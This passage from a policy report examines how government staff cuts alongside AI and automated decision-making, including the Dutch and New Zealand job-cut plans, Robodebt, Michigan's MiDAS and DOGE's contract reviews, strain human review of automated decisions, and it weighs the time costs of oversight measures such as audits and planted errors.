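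### What people can report about themselves

Almost everyone who collects or publishes this evidence has a stake in the results. The FDA represents the staff whose jobs are at stake, and wants departments to keep the savings they make from AI. Employers need to justify what they have spent, and Microsoft sells the assistant used in the government's trial. These interests may affect which questions staff are asked, though they don't make the numbers false. Employers have a reason to ask about hours saved, but neither side gains much by asking staff whether they approve things they haven't read.

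Staff have reason to be guarded in interviews. Social workers are responsible for every note they approve, so telling a researcher that they skimmed would mean admitting to a breach of professional standards. They probably skim more than they report in interviews. Kawakami and colleagues avoided some of this problem by watching staff work at Allegheny County's hotline, although people may check more carefully when someone is watching.

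People may also be unaware of how much they rely on a tool. The one participant in Snow's study who deferred to the software had said early in the interview that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. Snow later asked her what she would do about a child with five flags whom the participant had met and had no concerns about. She said she would investigate immediately, because with five flags something had to be going on. Snow thinks this may have been caution about a child's safety more than trust in the software, and the participant might have been less willing to close a case just because it had no flags.

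## Budget plans, audits and inquiries where staff cuts met automation

A staff cut raises workload only if the work doesn't shrink with it. The Dutch, New Zealand and British governments expect AI to take over some of the work of the staff they hope to cut, and their budget documents show how far they have tested that expectation. Inquiries into older schemes show what went wrong when software took over staff's work.

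### The Dutch plan to cut 25,000 jobs

In October 2026, the Dutch government announced that it would cut central government's running costs by €900 million in 2027, rising to €3.5 billion a year from 2035. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet werkt aan slagvaardige overheid* (2026) puts the reduction at about 25,000 full-time posts. Central government had 160,016 such posts at the end of 2025, according to Rijksoverheid's annual figures (2026), so the plan would cut nearly one in six. The police and the armed forces are exempt. Some departments could lose 45% or even 60% of their staff, according to a letter to parliament described in The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026).

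The government justifies the cuts partly by saying there will be less work to do. It wants to scrap or simplify at least 500 rules a year and let agencies share data, so people don't have to supply the same information twice. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, it said that cutting staff was not a goal in itself and that scarce workers should go where the shortages are greatest, such as schools and health care. Eric van der Burg, the state secretary in charge, gives tax returns as an example of work that needs fewer people when digital systems do much of the checking.

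In EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren*, Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public service, doubts the work will shrink. Van der Meer points to shortages in prisons and other services and expects politicians to keep adding rules. Van der Meer also thinks Van der Burg overrates AI, because much of the work involves direct contact with citizens and businesses. Joop's *Eric van der Burg (VVD) wil minder transparante overheid*, an opinion article, says the tax authority already lacks the staff to collect everything it is owed.

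The announcement sets aside no staff time for checking what the software produces. The cabinet will not publish its goals and savings plans for AI until the first quarter of 2027, so it chose the total before working out how much of that total AI could deliver.

Parliament has passed several non-binding motions asking the government to raise productivity by 20% through AI. By a rough calculation, if the government achieved that everywhere, the same work would take about 26,700 fewer people. Cutting 25,000 posts would use up nearly all of that gain and leave the remaining staff with almost no extra time for checking. If productivity rose by only 10%, each remaining person would have about 8% more work than now. Scrapping rules would ease the pressure, but AI may also bring in more work. The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs* (2026) cites a study by Chris Schmitz of the Hertie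 School in Berlin and colleagues, who documented 84 cases in 11 countries in which people used AI to flood governments with complaints, court claims and other requests.

The cut may also not happen. In March 2025, an earlier cabinet announced a 22% budget cut worth €1 billion a year, according to Rijksoverheid (2025), yet the number of posts grew by 1.9% that year. In a parliamentary motion, Van Dijck (2026) complained that central government had gained 30,000 staff in five years despite announced cuts. Headcount alone can be misleading, though, because the earlier cabinet wanted ministries to reduce outside contractors first. The contractors' share fell from 15.4% to 13.1% in 2025, and an office that loses contractors can have more work per person even if its own staff grows.

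The government also wants to carry out far fewer than the roughly 400 policy evaluations it now does each year. That would save staff time, but it could leave fewer people checking whether decisions get worse.

### New Zealand's smaller public service

New Zealand's government announced in May 2026 that it would cut about 8,700 public service jobs, or 14%, by mid-2029. According to AP's *New Zealand’s government plans to cut 14% of public sector jobs* (2026), most agencies would lose 2% of their funding in the first year and 5% in each of the next two. After all three cuts, these agencies would have about 12% less money, before accounting for inflation.

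New Zealand's government aims to have a public service of about 55,000 people, or 1% of the population. *Public service to be overhauled* (New Zealand Government, 2026) describes that share as the historic norm. The government says that back-office staff grew much faster than frontline staff between 2017 and 2023. It plans to reach the target gradually by using digital tools, merging agencies and not replacing people who leave. It expects to save NZ$2.4 billion, which it plans to spend on health, education, infrastructure, defence and the police.

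Officials were less confident in private. RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs* (2026) describes 16 documents that led up to the decision. In April, officials told the minister that a target of 55,000 could increase risks to performance and advised allowing two more years. Brian Roche, the public service commissioner, supported the faster timetable and wanted 55,000 to be a minimum cut, so that the government would get the full value of AI. He acknowledged that ministers and chief executives would have to tolerate more risk.

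RNZ found little detailed modelling of the savings or of what using more AI would cost, though the government had redacted most of one important document about carrying out the cuts. If ministers had no good estimate of the cost of AI, they are unlikely to have had one of the time needed to check it.

The promise to protect frontline staff may also help less than it seems to. The commission warned ministers that many back-office jobs indirectly support the front line, and that cutting them could affect services and the uptake of new technology. The people who correct a database or investigate why a tool keeps producing odd results probably count as back-office staff. If they leave, a caseworker may have more errors to catch even if their caseload stays the same.

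News Wire's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third* (2026), which relies on a union's account, reports a proposal to cut permanent posts from 158 to 113 at the agency that leads the government's use of digital technology. Since 24 of the 158 posts were vacant, the number of permanent staff would fall by about 21. Abolishing a vacant post saves money without adding to anyone's present workload, so the number of posts cut can exaggerate the pressure on staff.

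The public service as a whole has barely shrunk so far. It had 63,912 full-time posts in June 2026, according to official figures cited in Poole's blog post *Hot off the Press on the SIZE of the Public Service* (2026). That was 2% more than a year earlier and only 312 fewer than when the government took office in 2023. The November election left no bloc with a majority (AP, *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election*, 2026), so the rest of the plan depends on coalition talks.

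### Automated welfare decisions

New Zealand has widened the use of automated decisions about welfare benefits. A law passed in May 2026 lets the Ministry of Social Development use software to make them without substantial human involvement. This goes further than decision support, because no official has to accept or reject a recommendation.

In *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the New Zealand Government says that software will make only straightforward decisions and that case managers will have more time for people. The first claim is plausible for some decisions. The Ministry of Social Development gives a winter heating payment to more than 900,000 people, and its *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* estimates that granting it by hand would take about 600 staff eight weeks. That is roughly 13 minutes per person for a decision that in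 most cases involves little judgement.

The Ministry of Social Development has also kept some human checks. When it reviews a benefit, its software can continue the payment if the recipient confirms their details. But according to the ministry's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026), staff must first consider whether they need more information if the recipient has reported no change in housing costs, disability costs or income for three years, or if the recipient gets only supplementary help and reports no income. These rules direct staff to cases where the records are more likely to be wrong.

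The disclosure statement does not estimate how many of these cases there will be or how much staff time they will take. It does give a savings figure of NZ$158 million over five years, after operating costs, for the whole package of automation and regular reviews. The Privacy Commissioner's office welcomed the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about giving the ministry such a broad power to automate. The ministry thought the safeguards were sufficient.

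### Forms that waited too long

An earlier part of the same package had already caused two different problems. Since March 2026, the ministry has had to review certain benefits at least once every 52 weeks, with software handling part of the process.

Thousands of pensioners and veterans missed their winter heating payment. According to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026), the law had left it off a list of payments exempt from suspension. The mistake was in the rules, so giving each caseworker more time would not have fixed it.

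The second failure had more to do with workload. Many people confirmed their details, but staff fell behind in processing the replies, and the ministry wrongly stopped some people's benefits. *Another bungle over benefits*, in the Otago Daily Times, reports that Louise Upston, the responsible minister, told Parliament the ministry had expected more people to reply online instead of on paper. The disclosure statement for the later law says that software suspends a benefit when the recipient does not reply in time. If the earlier reviews worked the same way, a returned form that staff had not opened would have counted as no reply.

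The PSA, New Zealand's largest public service union, blames job cuts for both failures. It says 6,270 pensioners missed the heating payment and 14,450 people had other benefits wrongly cut (PSA (2026)). The union also warns in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) that the ministry no longer has enough staff to monitor automated decisions. The ministry had told reporters that it could not say how many people the delays had affected because the information was in individual files.

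The union's explanation is weak for the first failure but plausible for the second, although a badly wrong forecast of paper forms could have overwhelmed a fully staffed office too. The number of forms per processor before and after the job cuts would show how much the cuts and the forecast each contributed.

Workload seems to have led to wrong decisions here without anyone relying too much on a recommendation. Studies of overreliance would not detect this, because they examine what officials do once they have both the recommendation and the evidence, and here the evidence was still in a backlog of post.

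### British savings estimates

The British government expects digital technology and AI to save £45 billion a year, a figure repeated in the National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key*. The figure comes from a January 2025 government review that estimated how much fuller digitisation of public services could save, so AI would account for only part of it. The savings would equal about 17% of the £260 billion annual cost of the public sector's 6.2 million workers, though not all of the savings would come from staff.

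The government's plans for the civil service itself are more modest. In March 2025, it set out to cut departments' administrative budgets by about 15% by the end of the decade. Rachel Reeves, as chancellor, suggested that around 10,000 jobs could be cut, or about 2% of a civil service of more than 500,000 people.

In October 2026, the Treasury listed £16 billion of efficiencies and savings, but according to the Straits Times analysis of the Dutch plan, it gave no monetary figure for AI. The list therefore cannot be used to estimate how much staff time the Treasury expects AI to save, or how much of that time officials would need for checking.

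The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, supports the aim of saving money with AI. It wants departments to plan for how AI will change staffing, test different assumptions about demand and productivity, and deal with shortages before they affect services. It finds that the quality of workforce planning varies across government. In 2025, departments had to submit workforce plans with their spending bids for the first time, which should make it easier to see whether they have allowed any time for staff to check AI recommendations.

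A Child Benefit case shows that an agency can remove a useful check without cutting staff. HMRC, the tax authority, used Home Office travel records to find parents who had left the country but still claimed the benefit. In 2025 it suspended payments to about 23,500 families, many of whom still lived in Britain. HMRC later acknowledged that after a pilot it had dropped a routine check against payroll records, which could have shown that a parent was still working in the country. The audit office found that HMRC had insufficient governance and had not considered the effect on claimants. In the summary of its findings, it did not attribute the problem to a shortage of staff.

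### Australia and Michigan took people out of the process

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of an agency removing human review to save money. The welfare department compared the earnings people had reported to it with their tax records. This produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but staff had time to investigate only around 20,000. They often asked the employer for payroll records before deciding that someone owed money.

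From 2016, the department automated the process and made recipients responsible for explaining the discrepancy. At the peak, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases staff had previously investigated in a year. When people did not supply payslips, the system often divided their annual income evenly across 26 fortnights.

Averaging income could create a debt where there was none. For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while receiving benefits. Their annual income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so they seemed to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

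A call to the employer would have revealed the mistake, but the department had largely stopped making those calls. It wrongly collected about A$750 million from some 381,000 people before the government abandoned the averaging and agreed to repay them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, treated removing human involvement as an important cause of the harm. But it also blamed ministers and senior officials for pursuing savings, disregarding legal problems and failing to act on warnings.

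More staff would not have made Robodebt lawful. The department brought people back into the process in later versions but kept using averages until late 2019. An official who had time to notice the problem but was instructed to accept the averaged figure could do little about it. The scheme's later years are therefore poor evidence about workload.

Michigan automated accusations of unemployment fraud in October 2013, around the time its unemployment agency shed about 400 workers, roughly a third of its staff. The software, MiDAS, looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It sent questionnaires to claimants, often through online accounts they no longer used. If someone did not answer within ten days, the system could determine that they had committed fraud and demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread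 people's earnings evenly over a longer period.

For almost two years, the agency let the software make many of these findings alone. The agency's own review, completed in 2017, found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 made with some staff involvement.

Human involvement may have prevented many false accusations, but the two groups of cases could also have differed from the start. A 44% error rate is still very high, so having a person somewhere in the process was not enough. The agency had lost many people, and overwork may explain the errors, but so may poor instructions or poor data. The review's error rates cannot separate these causes.

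In both places, the savings depended on removing most of the human work. In Michigan, the agency thought it could manage with fewer people partly because of the software. In the usual account of staff cuts, an agency loses people first, and those who remain gradually check less.

### Little time to review contracts in Washington

In other cases, people still formally made the decision but had little time to do so. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in 2025 to cut federal spending, used AI to look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and published its findings in June 2025.

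The software gave a language model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and asked it to judge whether the work was essential. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also valued more than 1,000 contracts at US$34 million each, although some were worth only about US$35,000. The engineer who wrote the code told ProPublica that it had made mistakes and that nobody should simply follow its recommendations.

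The department said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them, but ProPublica reported that staff sometimes had only hours to justify keeping one. Even an expert would struggle to read a long contract, find out which hospitals depended on it and write a defence in that time. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the software's list, but it could not establish how many of them staff would have kept with more time.

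The department was also planning to cut as many as 80,000 jobs, though it later reduced that to about 30,000. However, the contract reviews were rushed mainly because a presidential order gave agencies 30 days to review their spending. The drive to save money led to both the job cuts and the hurried reviews, so their timing does not show that one caused the other.

A second case comes from court filings in a lawsuit over cancelled grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and archives. DOGE staff gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked it to say, in no more than 120 characters, whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The endowment cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over US$100 million.

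A person can read a 120-character answer in a few seconds, but checking it would mean opening the grant application. The endowment had specialists who knew the applications well, but the people in charge bypassed them when making the decisions. A shortage of staff can't explain this, because the specialists still worked there at the time. The endowment laid off most of its staff soon after it began cancelling the grants.

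### Failures attract inquiries

Robodebt and MiDAS became famous because they failed, so they don't show how often agencies fail after cutting human review and automating their decisions. Inquiry reports on two failures would read much the same whether four agencies had made these changes or 400, but the failure rate would be 50% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

Inquiries are also more likely to follow failures that harm many people in the same way. Thousands of people with false debts can find each other, hire lawyers and talk to journalists. But if a rushed benefits office refuses an extra 2% of valid claims, each person refused may think it was an isolated mistake. An official who wrongly approves a claim may never receive a complaint. Inquiries can therefore miss the modest decline in checking that seems more likely after an ordinary staff cut.

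The best counterexample would be an agency that cut staff, introduced AI and still made decisions as accurately as before. The US Social Security Administration comes fairly close, at least on service. In 2025 it lost about 7,000 of its 57,000 staff and used more automated help on its phone line. Its inspector general reported that December that callers' average wait had fallen from about 30 minutes in January to about seven in September.

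That is a large improvement, but the figure left out the time people spent waiting for a callback, and the agency had also moved staff from local offices to the phones. The figure also does not show whether decisions about benefits were as accurate as before. Measuring accuracy is harder than publishing monthly waiting times because someone has to decide a sample of cases again.

France could be a useful comparison because its government is giving public employees an AI assistant but says it won't accept AI that replaces them. In a ten-month trial, the assistant reduced the time spent writing by about 12% and summarising documents by 16%, according to the same Straits Times analysis. French officials might use some of the time saved to check the assistant's work, while Dutch officials could lose most of any time they save to the planned job cuts.

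## Tests of measures meant to keep human checking real

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, migration and the courts. *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the company that supplies the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and "necessary support" to do it.

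Neither article sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum caseload. An overworked official could argue that "necessary support" includes time, but Article 26 also leaves the organisation free to manage its own resources. The closest thing to a staffing rule is that at least two people must confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as a face picked out from camera footage, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

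None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses that concern public agencies. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner. The Dutch government plans to start saving on staff in 2027, so it could make several rounds of cuts before the rules apply to its existing software. Even then, the rules may not address the problem. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on providers and does not adequately account for context as a cause of the bias. A provider can warn officials about automation bias but does not control how many cases they get.

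The EU's general data protection rules already restrict decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three grounds for allowing them: a contract, a law that permits them, or the person's explicit consent. Britain loosened its version in February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

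An agency avoids these restrictions if a person is meaningfully involved in each decision, so it has a reason to describe its reviews as meaningful. The Dutch government, for example, told parliament that, under some conditions, software may select people for scrutiny without breaching the ban if consequences follow only after meaningful human review. In Britain, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply "meaningful involvement" inconsistently.

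Regulators mention time in their advice. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) tells organisations to give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time", but it doesn't interpret the law or specify a number of minutes. The Dutch data protection authority also named time constraints as a factor that can change decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*.

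### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, thinks that oversight rules can make matters worse. Green argues that people mostly cannot notice and correct the software's mistakes, as these rules require. The rules then give false reassurance, and agencies can adopt flawed tools because a person is supposedly watching. When something goes wrong, that person may be blamed instead of whoever bought the tool.

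An experiment by the European Commission's research centre supports the first part of this argument. In it, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with recommendations from an AI. The researchers designed one AI to reduce bias and left another uncorrected. According to EDPS, the professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

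But people can sometimes check recommendations well, and this is probably the best reply to Green. Allegheny County's staff caught many scores that were too low, and the Colorado teams that Grimon and Mills studied did at least as well with a score as a fixed rule would have. Someone looking at one child's case could know that the father was in jail, which nobody approving a tool in advance could have known.

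Green's alternative leaves room for this. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as a move from human to institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify and evaluate a tool and a democratic body must approve it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who has to prove that human checking works, and Green seems right that it should be the agency. This matters particularly when budgets are shrinking, because a test showing that officials catch most errors when each handles 40 cases a day doesn't show how many they would catch at 53. An agency that makes a large staff cut should therefore have to repeat the test.

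### What the measures cost

The hypothetical office described earlier handles 160 cases a day. Together, four officials would have 720 minutes a day for checking, and three would have 300. The table covers the office with three officials and uses guesses about how long each measure takes.

| Measure | Assumed time | Minutes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Official records a view before seeing the recommendation | 30 seconds for every case | 80 |
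| Prompt that makes the official stop and think | One minute for every case | 160 |
| Written reasons for accepting as well as rejecting | One minute for every case | 160 |
| Second person repeats each check | Nine minutes for each of 33 checks | About 300 |
| Audit of a random sample | Nine minutes for each of five cases | 45 |
| Planted errors | 30 minutes to prepare one a day | 30 |

EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions, which may be right when an office already checks everything. But if the first check finds 80% of errors, the second can find at most the remaining 20%. If the second also finds 80% of the errors left, it catches 16% of the original errors. Spending the same nine minutes on an unchecked case would catch five times as many. An office that can check only a fifth of its cases should not check any of them twice, except perhaps where a mistake would be catastrophic.

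### Thinking before and after the recommendation

Some experimental evidence supports asking officials for their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. In the study by Swaroop and colleagues, overreliance rose only marginally under time pressure among people who decided before they saw the advice. Recording the first judgement also lets an agency tell whether an official changed their mind or already agreed with the recommendation.

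People who write down a view first may then defend it. The score changed very few decisions in Douglas County, where teams opened it last, and seems to have helped more in Grimon and Mills's study, where teams saw it before their main discussion. So it might work best to record a provisional view early and hold the main discussion after seeing the score. An official who is far behind could still write down a guess without opening the file, which would waste the 30 seconds. EDPS suggests the method for tasks that are not time-sensitive, which excludes some of the offices that need it most.

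Prompts that force deliberation are harder to justify because they take time away from full checks. If the three officials spend 160 minutes a day answering them, they have 140 left, enough for about 16 full checks instead of 33. To make up for the lost checks, the prompts would have to expose roughly one in ten of the errors that the remaining checks miss. A specific question, such as whether the caller mentioned anyone who is missing from the records, could do this, but a box that reads "Are you sure?" probably won't for long. Allegheny's staff came to see even the written explanation for an override as a chore.

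Britain's Cabinet Office has tried prompting people earlier, while a team is still designing or introducing a tool. The OECD's *Applying Behavioural Science in the Italian Public Administration* describes a toolkit that helps teams identify hidden risks and bring in varied groups to challenge AI output. The Cabinet Office tested it on Assist, an AI tool used by more than 200 government teams, and concluded that risks such as staff blindly following advice were common but preventable. Using the toolkit adds no time to each case for busy caseworkers. However, identifying a risk in a workshop does not show that officials later catch more errors.

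### Reasons and blame

Some agencies, reportedly including the Home Office with its immigration tool, require reasons only when an official rejects a recommendation. Requiring reasons for both choices would remove the incentive to accept, but the notes would have to be short. If the three officials reject 16 recommendations a day and spend ten minutes explaining each, they write for 160 minutes. Ten-minute notes on all 160 cases would take 1,600 minutes, more than their whole working day. One-minute notes on every case would take 160 minutes, the same as ten-minute notes on rejections alone, and officials would no longer save time by suppressing their doubts.

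Short notes can turn into stock phrases. An agency could reduce this by asking for one fact from the file that supports the decision, since staff would at least have to open the file to find it. But the case for equal paperwork rests mainly on the incentive, so an agency would need to check that the notes lead staff to read more.

Accountability can make officials check recommendations more or less, depending on what they have to account for. EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland's job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. It also reports that Australian staff processed Robodebt notices without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume. In both places, officials checked less because they had good reason to worry about what their managers thought.

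Holding staff accountable for accuracy does little to separate careful officials from careless ones when the tool is accurate, because both get nearly the same results. The Swiss experiment by Arni and Körtner suggests another danger, since caseworkers there seem to have put extra effort into the people whose failure would look worst. It would probably be fairer to judge officials on whether they looked at the available evidence, but someone would have to reopen the file to check.

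### How many cases an audit needs

A random audit can estimate how many errors get past officials, but it needs more cases than one might expect. In the hypothetical office, four officials who choose cases at random miss 4.8 errors in 160 cases, or 3.0%. After one of them leaves, the other three miss 6.7, or about 4.2%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of cases to audit in each period is roughly

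n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level, the audit would need about 4,000 cases before the cut and another 4,000 after it. At nine minutes per case, and assuming the auditor never misses an error, this would occupy one person for about 170 working days. An office auditing five cases a day would need more than three years for each period. If the rate of missed errors doubled from 3% to 6%, about 750 cases in each period would be enough.

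A small monthly sample can reveal a disastrous decline but will usually miss the smaller one that an ordinary staff cut might cause. EDPS advises sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. This finds more errors per hour, but an auditor then has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

Planting errors takes far less time than a random audit because the auditor doesn't have to search for them. Four officials who check half their cases and find 80% of the errors in those cases would catch 40% of planted errors, while three would catch about 17%. About 55 planted errors in each period would be enough to detect that drop. At half an hour each, all 110 would take 55 hours, compared with 1,200 hours for the random audit.

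The idea of planting errors comes from baggage screening, where software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. EDPS thinks this could keep people alert when they oversee other kinds of software. People tend to miss rare targets, and planted errors may also help with that by making errors more common. EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias.

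A case file is harder to fake than an X-ray. Officials might learn to recognise invented families, and would then catch the planted errors while missing real ones. Planted errors also show only whether officials catch the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. An agency that gives a real child a false score must be certain to withdraw it before anyone acts on it. Invented cases are much safer, but they still take up time that real families need.

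### Sending only uncertain cases to people

An agency could save the most time by letting software decide the clear cases and sending the rest to officials. Suppose the software can pick out the 32 cases that contain five of the office's eight errors. Handling and fully checking those cases would take 480 minutes, which two officials could easily do. They would miss one of the five errors, and no one would see the three errors in the cases the software decides. That makes four missed errors, no more than when three officials handle all 160 cases and check the riskiest first.

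This depends on the software identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong, and the EDPS warns that such systems often can't assess their own limits. For example, empty records can produce a low score with high confidence. A person might notice the problem during the six minutes of basic handling, but under this arrangement nobody would see the case.

The other 128 cases would also become subject to data protection law's restrictions on solely automated decisions if the decisions were significant, because no person would review them. Under the ICO's draft guidance in Britain, spot checks would not avoid these restrictions.

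### Caseload limits and a trial in Peru

Capping caseloads is the most direct response to overwork, and the findings on patent examiners give some reason to expect that people with more time will make better decisions. But caps also cause delays. A cap that let the three officials keep checking half their cases would add 40 cases a day to the backlog. A cap is also not much use unless it brings in staff, and such rules don't always do that. Oklahoma's rule on school counsellors added only about a sixth of a post when a school crossed the threshold.

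An agency that can't hire might still be able to distribute work better. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested this at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which had a large backlog of cases against companies. For the second half of 2023, the agency gave 56 randomly chosen analysts case lists that an algorithm had drawn up to balance their workloads. Managers assigned cases to another 39 analysts as usual. Some of the 1,405 cases, chosen at random, also came with suggested dates for completing each stage.

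Analysts normally finished about 40% of their cases by the end of the year, but the share was about five percentage points lower for those given the algorithm's lists. Most of the drop came from complex cases, which managers had been giving to experienced analysts. The algorithm largely stopped doing this. It is also unclear how much the algorithm evened out workloads. The number of cases per analyst varied almost as much on its lists as on the managers' (a standard deviation of 5.4 compared with 5.7), so any balancing must have been mainly in the expected hours of work.

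Suggested dates raised the share of cases finished on time by about four percentage points, a borderline result that falls short of the usual 5% level of significance. Ferreira and Cermeño León think the dates helped mainly when managers, rather than the algorithm, had assigned the cases, but the difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance. Analysts may also have moved dated cases ahead of undated ones without getting more done overall. Among analysts with the algorithm's lists, those with more dated cases did not clearly finish more cases.

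The researchers found no sign of lower quality in fines or appeals, but they could observe these only for cases that had progressed far enough. They had also planned to use the number of corrections to analysts' work but could not obtain it. The analysts were not checking AI recommendations. For an overloaded agency that uses such recommendations, the trial is a reason to let managers assign difficult files to experienced people. Deadlines are easy to set and may help clear a backlog, but they could also encourage officials to accept a recommendation just to finish on time.

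### Keeping the time that AI saves

All of these measures need staff time, and one way to fund it is the FDA's proposal that departments keep and reinvest what they save with AI. In the asylum pilot, officials saved 23 minutes per case. If the Home Office reserved nine of those minutes for checking the summary against the transcript, officials would still save 14.

Dumfries and Galloway Council has tried something close to this. It refused to fill the time saved by its transcription tool with extra cases, but its children's staff worked so much unpaid overtime that the saving might only have let them go home on time. Departments in a similar position would have to give staff back more than the first few hours saved before anyone had time for extra checks. They would also have to keep that time from being cut in the next budget round, which may be hard when a government sets its savings total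 first, as the Dutch cabinet did.
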